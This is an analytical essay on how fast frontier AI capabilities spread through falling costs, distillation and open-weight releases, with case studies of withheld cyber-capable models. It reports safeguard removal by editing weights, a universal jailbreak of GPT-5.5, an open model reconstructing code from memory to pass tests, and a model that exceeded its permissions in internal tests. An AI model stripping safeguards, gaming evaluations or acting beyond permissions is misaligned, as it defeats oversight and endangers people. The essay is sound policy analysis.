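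The essay's own best guess is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. It describes even this rate as hard to believe in one respect, because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so it would imply a million-fold improvement between two models whose designs don't look that different. Better training data, some of it written by other models, may explain much of that improvement.

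The table applies four of these rates to the $1 billion capability, ignoring the smaller gains from cheaper chips.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Cost after two years | Time until it costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | $111 million | 25 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | $28 million | 15 months |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | $4 million | 10 months |
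| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | $280,000 | 7 months |

The last row looks implausible over two years, since it would put a frontier model within reach of a small business. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could reach the same capability after about two years. *The Closing Window* warns that if the trend continued for long enough, a single consumer graphics chip might be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments could not then prevent such training by monitoring large data centres.

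### How closely closed rivals follow each other

The richest American developers don't have to wait for costs to fall. Their record shows how long a lead lasts when rivals can't download the leader's model but can afford to build their own. Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, first place changed 17 times, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks.

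Those seven weeks don't measure how long a rival company needs to catch up, because the index ranks models, and a company's new model often replaces its own earlier one as leader. OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini, and its GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, including increases too small to be statistically significant.

Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in late 2025, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, which is a little over four months of progress at the frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year. The gaps in Epoch AI's scores for 2026 look similar. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April, scored almost exactly what OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored in December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which had been released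 47 days earlier.

All these models were closed, so nobody needed a rival's weights to get this close. The work may not have been fully independent, because these companies hire each other's staff and, if Musk's testimony is right, distil each other's models. Still, 47 days leaves little time for copying. Training a flagship model usually takes months, so Anthropic had probably done most of the work on Fable 5 before GPT-5.5 Pro went on sale.

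The index covers only released models, so a company that withholds its best system, whether the cautious leader or a rival, may be further ahead than its score suggests.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024 and the full model in December. o1 was the first widely used reasoning model, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

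When OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation that month, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, credited DeepSeek with new ideas built on other people's published work. LeCun had a stake in the argument too, since Meta published its own models' weights.

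There is good evidence that DeepSeek did substantial work of its own. It started with a stockpile of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and couldn't easily buy more advanced ones, so its engineers found ways to save memory and move data between chips more efficiently. Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, quoted in UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, says many of these ideas weren't new but combining them was a remarkable feat. DeepSeek also published its main method, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from customers, so DeepSeek could not simply have bought the worked solutions that distillers most want.

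Even if the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 came from reinforcement learning, the model may still have benefited from copying. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model of its own, which may have learned from ChatGPT's answers. That could have happened without anyone at DeepSeek querying ChatGPT, because by 2024 people had posted a great deal of ChatGPT's writing on the web.

DeepSeek also learned from o1's release. OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length, and that more of it gave better results. A developer already working on the idea now knew that it was worth a large investment. R1 therefore probably drew on published research, the work of DeepSeek's engineers, OpenAI's announcement and perhaps answers from OpenAI's models. Only DeepSeek's training records could show how much of OpenAI's text went into R1, and even they couldn't show what DeepSeek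 would have tried if o1 had stayed secret.

80,000 Hours reports an attempt to separate these influences for Chinese developers in general. Researchers estimate that, on computing power alone, China should be about 13 months behind the United States, but its best models are only about six and a half months behind. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which is worth as much as four times the chips. These two figures are consistent because a country with a sixteenth of its rival's chips would halve the gap, on a logarithmic scale, by quadrupling its supply.

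Not all of the difference should be attributed to copying, though. DeepSeek's savings on chips and anything Chinese researchers learned from published papers would also bring China closer than its computing power suggests. The 13 months are therefore best read as an upper estimate of how far Chinese developers would trail if they copied nothing. On Epoch AI's index, Meta and Anthropic trailed OpenAI by four months or less.

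## What changes when a capability can be downloaded?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to o1. Because R1's weights were public, a company that wanted its abilities could download the weights instead of querying a competitor's service or paying for its own training run.

A cautious leading developer has more reason to worry about a rival publishing a model's weights than about a rival selling the same capability as a paid service. Even if the paid service's safeguards are weak, the rival can strengthen them later if customers, courts or its government push it to, but a developer that publishes weights can't do that for copies people have already downloaded.

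### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that sells access to a model uses programs called classifiers to screen prompts and answers for signs of misuse, and its staff investigate suspicious accounts. The company can ban a customer, repair a weak safeguard for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights.

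The safeguard that remains is the model's own tendency to refuse. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but the results of that training are stored in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers edited the model's weights to make it refuse less, and that it could still do most of its normal work.

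Attackers may not even need to do that. The nonprofit SaferAI gave Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with possible military or criminal uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that well-meaning users can also damage a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it. It adds that licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

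A developer cannot monitor how people use a model they have downloaded. Anthropic could count Alibaba's exchanges with Claude because every request passed through Anthropic's servers. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own machines leaves the developer no such record.

Downloaded copies also remain usable after a developer discovers a dangerous flaw and publishes a corrected version, and people who want to exploit the flaw have every reason to keep the old one. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* and say that open release has no "undo" function.

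Finally, every later developer can start from the published model. A company that could not have afforded to train GLM-5.3 can adapt it for a small fraction of the cost. It can also distil the model more easily than a paying customer could, because it can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token. By mid-2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to Özcan and colleagues.

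Someone who downloads a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run them, though. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, describes for serving it uses at least 64 AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla thinks most people who have the file can't run it. On an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. But an attacker can rent chips for a few days, which costs far less than training a model.

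### Why companies give their models away

Developers earn little from releasing models openly. China's six leading AI companies, most of which publish their best models, together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, providers of closed models took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025. Once a model's weights are public, any hosting company can serve it, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model and leaves little to pay for training.

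Companies publish anyway, partly to get more people to use their models. Free models spread quickly, and programmers who have built products on one are likely to try its successor. A shortage of chips adds to this motive in China. When Moonshot launched Kimi K2 in 2025, so many people tried it that the service became very slow. Foreign hosts such as Hugging Face can buy the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek can't easily get. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* explains that publishing the weights lets foreign hosts serve customers the developer can't.

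Publishing may also help with hiring. Seger and colleagues list a growing pool of talent as a benefit of open-source software, and say that many AI researchers value openness both personally and professionally. A laboratory that lets its staff publish should find it easier to recruit them, but this is an inference from how researchers describe themselves, and nobody seems to have measured it.

Open release also puts pressure on a leader's prices. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that the average cost per task was $0.28 with DeepSeek's open V4-Pro and $12.50 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that when Kimi K3 reached first place on a popular ranking of programming ability in July 2026, the head of that ranking said investors might have to rethink their assumptions if businesses chose free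 models over expensive ones. A leader that earns less has less to spend on its next model and is probably less willing to run long safety tests.

These motives are strongest for followers. The company with the best model can charge a lot for it and would lose that income by publishing, while a company six months behind has few paying customers to lose. As a follower catches up, it has more reason to stop publishing. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in 2025, but Epoch AI lists its stronger successor, Muse Spark, as available only through an API. Alibaba has also restricted its large Qwen 4 model to an API. Commercial interest may therefore keep the best open models somewhat behind the best closed ones, but one follower with other priorities could catch up and still publish.

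### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI uses its general capability index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the latest date on which no model in the world was significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. It averaged four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months.

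The result depends heavily on what counts as "significantly" better. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random samples of the test results, and treats an open model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under this rule, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in April 2026, could count as level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 the previous November. When Epoch AI required the open model to actually score higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

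The gap in scores also suggests that four months is a low estimate. It averaged 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

AISI tests the models itself, and only on cyber skills. It gives each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest need an expert with ten years' experience. On these tasks GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

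AISI also has models attack simulated computer networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, but its range of 4 to 7 months is based on both tests. For open models released between January and September 2025, the range was 6 to 10 months.

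The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. It agreed with AISI that the model's cyber skills matched those of Opus 4.6, but found its overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. CAISI's findings therefore put the model four months behind in cyber skills and six months behind overall.

Mozilla estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months. It used figures from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take people. Mozilla estimated that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.

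Later news suggests the opposite. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Epoch AI had put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills. It also said that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, because American companies have made distillation harder and the government has restricted the rental of chips abroad. The nine-month figure is a projection that assumes these measures work, and no test has yet measured a lag that long.

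| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter test |
| CAISI | general ability of GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| AISI | cyber skills, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | cyber skills, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
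| Epoch AI, as reported by Tom's Hardware | cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | projection, November 2026 | up to 9 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tasks explains some of the disagreement. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers concentrate on improving the public scores. Changing the tests can also change the measured gap. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model trailed the leader by 3 points in September and 18 in November, but Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, so nobody can tell from these two numbers how much of the change was real.

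Tests of hacking skill can also be unreliable because they often use public code that a model may have seen in training. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which can reveal the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memorisation inflates the results of both open and closed models.

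Results also depend on how hard the testers try. A model often does better with tools and instructions designed for it. AISI says it made no special effort to provide these, so it probably underestimated the open models slightly. Attackers can keep working on a downloaded model for years and share whatever improvements they find.

Epoch AI's index leaves out models that developers keep to themselves, so the true frontier may be further ahead than its estimates suggest.

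A leading developer worried about unsafe releases can use the lag to estimate roughly how long a capability it has just started selling will stay behind a company's safeguards. AISI calls this period the preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. If the developer tests its model for several months before selling it and tells defenders about the capability during that time, it can give them more warning than the published figures imply.

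### The test of Kimi K3

Moonshot put Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the British and American institutes tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They tested it on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which means running the attacker's own program on the victim's computer.

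| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models had managed six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself once someone gives it a way in. Real networks may be harder because The Last Ones has no defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms.

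Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking the network. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but a criminal can buy only versions with the safeguards on. The table therefore overstates how far Kimi K3 trails the American models available to him. He can download Kimi K3 because Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, as TechInformed confirms.

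The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot had distilled Claude, whose classifiers block requests for advanced attacks. The copied answers would then contain few examples of hacking. This explanation is plausible, but it fits poorly with Anthropic's claim that distilled models gain cyber skills even when the copied text contains little about the subject.

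The weakness didn't last long among open models, whatever caused it. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic gave it ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws. Kumari reports that it built complete exploits in 50 of the 410 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, had managed 56. By this measure, open models lagged Mythos Preview by about four months.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so Anthropic's results need independent support, and Irregular's tests provide some. GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 attack scenarios and completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. But Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag closer to eight months.

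### Is open release too dangerous?

Seger and colleagues accept that openness has benefited ordinary software. When programmers publish their code, outsiders find flaws, and the fixes are usually cheap and quick to install. The paper argues that this won't hold for highly capable AI models. Finding a model's flaws is slow and expensive, and researchers often can't fix them cleanly, while an attacker can remove the safeguards or train the model in new dangerous skills. Seger and colleagues conclude that developers should not openly release some future models, at least at first. They expect that some of those models could become safe to publish later, as society gets better at defending itself.

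The best-known reply is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), in which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues ask critics to show an open model's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. Withholding a model does not protect anyone from information that is already in any library book.

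This is a sensible test, but its results differ greatly between developers. The first company to publish a model with a new dangerous capability adds a lot of risk. A second company that publishes an equally capable model a month later adds very little, since attackers already have the first one. The argument is therefore weakest for the first release, which matters most. Small additions can also accumulate. If each of ten releases raised the yearly chance of a serious attack by one percentage point, every developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference, even though together they had raised the chance by ten points.

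Advocates of openness also want more people to examine powerful models. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that most people will use AI to create and protect, and that society is safer if its best security experts and biologists can study the full models. AISI agrees that some safety research needs the weights, including work by one of its own teams. Open models can also help in emergencies. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Seger and colleagues reply that a developer can give vetted researchers deeper access without publishing the weights. That would help planned research but not a company under sudden attack.

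Howard worries mainly about power, because someone who holds the full model can use it for anything, while customers get only the narrow service its owner allows. He argues that if AI becomes powerful enough to threaten everyone, a few companies with unrestricted access could become more powerful than any state. People who want power would then try to take over those companies or steal their models. Secrecy wouldn't keep the models from the rich or the unscrupulous, and everyone else would have nothing to defend themselves with.

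A careful leader can't dismiss this argument, because withholding a dangerous model also gives the leader sole use of it. But the argument is stronger against permanent secrecy than against a delay of a few months. Publication also spreads power unevenly. A model that needs 64 chips mostly strengthens companies and governments that already have data centres, although smaller firms can rent access to the model from them.

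### Lambert's second thoughts

In early autumn 2026, Lambert, who builds open models, wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and that little had visibly changed in the month or more since its weights became public. He expected more security incidents from such models but no collapse, and thought those who had predicted one were turning out to be wrong.

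A wave of serious security flaws then appeared in widely used software such as GitLab, and people began to call it Black October. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He now expected a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that.

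Lambert still thinks a dangerous tool is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it. A criminal with the same page would also have to get people to visit it, and Mozilla could repair the browser once it learned of the flaw. He also takes reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is working.

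Neither his first conclusion nor his doubts rest on much data. A month without a disaster is a short trial, since attackers need time to learn a new tool and victims may not discover a break-in for months. A rise in reported flaws doesn't show that open models caused harm either. Defenders also find and report flaws, often using closed models, and once a flaw is reported, others can fix it.

### Releasing in stages

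Several proposals are meant to keep some benefits of openness while delaying the most dangerous releases. Seger and colleagues suggest a staged release, in which a developer gives access to a few testers, then to more users, and publishes the weights only if no serious problem appears. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety. A developer could publish a model freely if it had credible evidence that the risks could be controlled, and would restrict access to a model that posed a credible threat of misuse.

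Zhipu has tried something similar. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company sold access to GLM-5.3 first and delayed publishing the weights to finish its safety work. The published model still refused nothing in Irregular's attack scenarios. The delay may have given defenders a little time, but it didn't produce lasting safeguards.

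Defenders can use such a delay even if the safeguards fail. Howard, who opposes licensing for AI developers, wants governments to find and protect the systems an attacker would target, such as machines that print DNA. That work takes time, and a staged release provides some of it. A tier system would provide much more if every capable developer followed it. But Özcan and colleagues found no common standard in 2025, and observed that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

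## What happened when developers withheld a model?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a one-line prompt with several plausible paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk, so it released the model in stages, starting with a much smaller version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

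By then anyone could download a replica. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own model of the same size. They had rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description of it and used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. OpenAI had kept a model of this size from the public for six months. For the last eleven weeks that it withheld its own, people could get one elsewhere.

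Keeping GPT-2's weights secret achieved little because the method was public and the computing was cheap. The case is a poor guide to a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, or one whose method is also secret. No one knows whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and some critics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated from the start. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and hoped it would get other developers to think about misuse before they published.

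### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview could also write exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a computer. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, the model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship model managed two.

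Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source programs. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined an initiative called Project Glasswing. Anthropic offered the testers up to $100 million of free use. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for such dangers, expected other companies to release similar models in 6 to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027.

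OpenAI was closer than that. The same article reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small group of companies, and within two weeks it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it also kept from the general public. On 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, it released GPT-5.5, so it must have been working on that model long before it heard of Mythos Preview.

AISI tested both models on The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. On 30 April AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, which it later reported as 3. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that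 the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. On AISI's hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference The Decoder notes is within the margin of error.

But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's partners had this newer version, so GPT-5.5 had matched a weaker model than the one they were using.

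Ten attempts per model are too few to show that a model with 6 successes is better than one with 3. If two equally good models had 9 successes between them in ten attempts each, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 37% of the time.

OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards and gave vetted security workers versions with fewer restrictions. AISI warned that its test scores didn't necessarily reflect what ordinary users could get from the model. When its experts tested the safeguards, they found a universal jailbreak, a technique that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. So within weeks, a skill that Anthropic considered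 too dangerous to sell was on general sale, though with safeguards.

Anthropic wasn't deciding entirely alone by this point. In late April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had urged it not to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview. On 9 June, Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, which was still not available to the general public, and Fable 5, which it sold more widely. Later that month, it was fighting American export controls that barred it from letting foreign nationals use its models.

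On 22 June, while that dispute continued, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*. This comparison isn't very informative, because the best models are probably close to the highest score that CyberGym allows.

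In July AISI cautioned that open models' recent progress could not be used to predict whether they would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. The next month Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open model that built complete Chrome exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview had.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Anthropic could no longer decide alone who used these skills, but OpenAI could still block requests and ban customers. Once Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, no company could do either. This was the first clearly unsafe release of these skills, and it came about four months after Anthropic's announcement.

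### How large was Anthropic's lead?

Epoch AI wanted a better measure than a handful of simulated attacks, so *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests of hacking skill into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

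The central estimate is that ordinary progress would have produced a model as good as Mythos Preview around November 2026, near the early end of Graham's forecast. Mythos Preview's lead is shorter when measured on individual tests.

| What a later model matched | Model | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| The early Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 16 days |
| The partners' version on The Last Ones | GPT-5.6 Sol | about three months |
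| Mythos Preview's rate of building Chrome exploits | GLM-5.3 (open) | about four months |

The middle row is based on AISI results from July, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 both nearly completed the simulation, according to The Decoder. The maximum score is 32 steps, so this test would not show any remaining lead.

Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview improved most clearly on earlier models in writing exploits. It is less sure that the model was better at finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at that. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. But curl was an unusually hard test, because the maintainers had already fixed the easy flaws that other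 tools found.

The security company XBOW found a larger difference. In its tests, Mythos Preview missed roughly 8% of flaws and GPT-5.5 missed roughly 12%. XBOW called Mythos Preview a major advance, but also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A rival or an attacker can therefore make up for some of a weaker model's disadvantage by running it for longer.

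AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. If small models that anyone can download had the same ability as Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have been withholding very little.

However, AISLE's test left out most of the search, because it showed the models only the section of code that contained each flaw, while Mythos Preview had worked through whole programs. A model that recognises a flaw in a few isolated lines may still miss it among millions of others, or may report too many false alarms for anyone to check. Schneier on Security mentions research on similar models that found nearly every real flaw but also described convincing but nonexistent flaws in code that programmers had already repaired. Epoch AI considers fewer false alarms one of Mythos Preview's main advantages,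 partly because a model that can write a working exploit can check its own findings.

Recognising a flaw is also easier than exploiting it. AISLE's result does support the narrower claim that defenders can find many flaws by running cheap models on small pieces of code in parallel, though attackers can use the same method.

Some critics dismissed the announcement as publicity. Anthropic did stand to gain from it, because calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is very capable. Anthropic may also have given up little by withholding the model. Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, and Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model.

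Schneier on Security adds that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings in a sample of 198, but it didn't say how often the model flagged sound code as flawed. These are fair complaints about the evidence available in April, but the tests by AISI and XBOW have since removed much of the doubt about the model's ability. The danger could therefore be real even if the announcement was also good publicity.

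### What the delay bought

Anthropic withheld the model so that defenders could repair software before attackers had anything similar. According to Graham, in a few weeks Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find many thousands of flaws that they estimated to be of high or critical severity, sometimes twice as many as they would normally find in a year.

Epoch AI's count of publicly recorded flaws is more useful because it doesn't depend on Anthropic. Across 21 large organisations, the number of high and critical flaws was about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. The May figure will probably rise, since people often record flaws some time after finding them.

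Individual partners described similar gains:

- Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new kinds of flaw.
- Palo Alto Networks said that advanced models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.
- Cloudflare found that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped it decide which minor flaws to fix.

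It is less clear how many of these flaws the partners would have missed without Mythos Preview, because they were also searching much harder than usual, with up to $100 million of free use. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In that case, the money and the warning helped more than the exclusive access did, and Anthropic could have provided both even if other developers had similar models.

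After a flaw is found, the software's maker still has to write a repair, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. Neither Graham's number nor Epoch AI's measures how often that happened. A published repair can even help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't updated.

The benefits went mainly to large companies. Schneier on Security calls it sensible to start with the makers of widely used software, but notes that hospitals, regional banks and factories depend on specialised programs that the chosen companies don't make. Mythos Preview would probably be worse at finding flaws in unfamiliar software by itself, but an attacker who knows a particular medical device well could make up for that. Schneier on Security also objects that a private company decided whose systems to defend first, and proposes funded access for academic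 researchers and specialists.

The Black October disclosures came six months after the announcement. They included the GitLab flaws and another called PHP2Shell, and the number of recorded flaws was rising exponentially, according to Lambert.

This could be evidence that the head start was too short or reached too few organisations, since serious flaws remained in October. But it could equally be the late stage of the repairs that Anthropic had wanted to start, since defenders report flaws too. The timing doesn't help to decide between these readings, because by October attackers and defenders could both use GLM-5.3, and OpenAI had been selling the more capable GPT-6 Astra since early September. It would help to know whether attackers used the October flaws before anyone reported them, and whether the flaws were in software that Anthropic's partners had checked.

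Lambert revisited predictions from April. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Nothing on that scale had happened by the end of October, two months after criminals gained access to an open model with some of the same skills. This counts against the strongest predictions, but it doesn't show that an open release in April would have been equally harmless, because by August large software makers had already spent four months finding flaws.

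The most likely benefit of the delay is that large companies found and fixed many flaws before criminals could get a comparable model without safeguards. There is little evidence of any wider protection.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI withheld a model for a different reason in September 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to GPT-6 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond what it had permission to do.

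Anthropic had worried mainly about what people would do with Mythos Preview, so it could reduce the danger by choosing its customers. Careful customer selection wouldn't have solved OpenAI's problem, since a model that exceeds its instructions can cause harm even while working for an honest customer.

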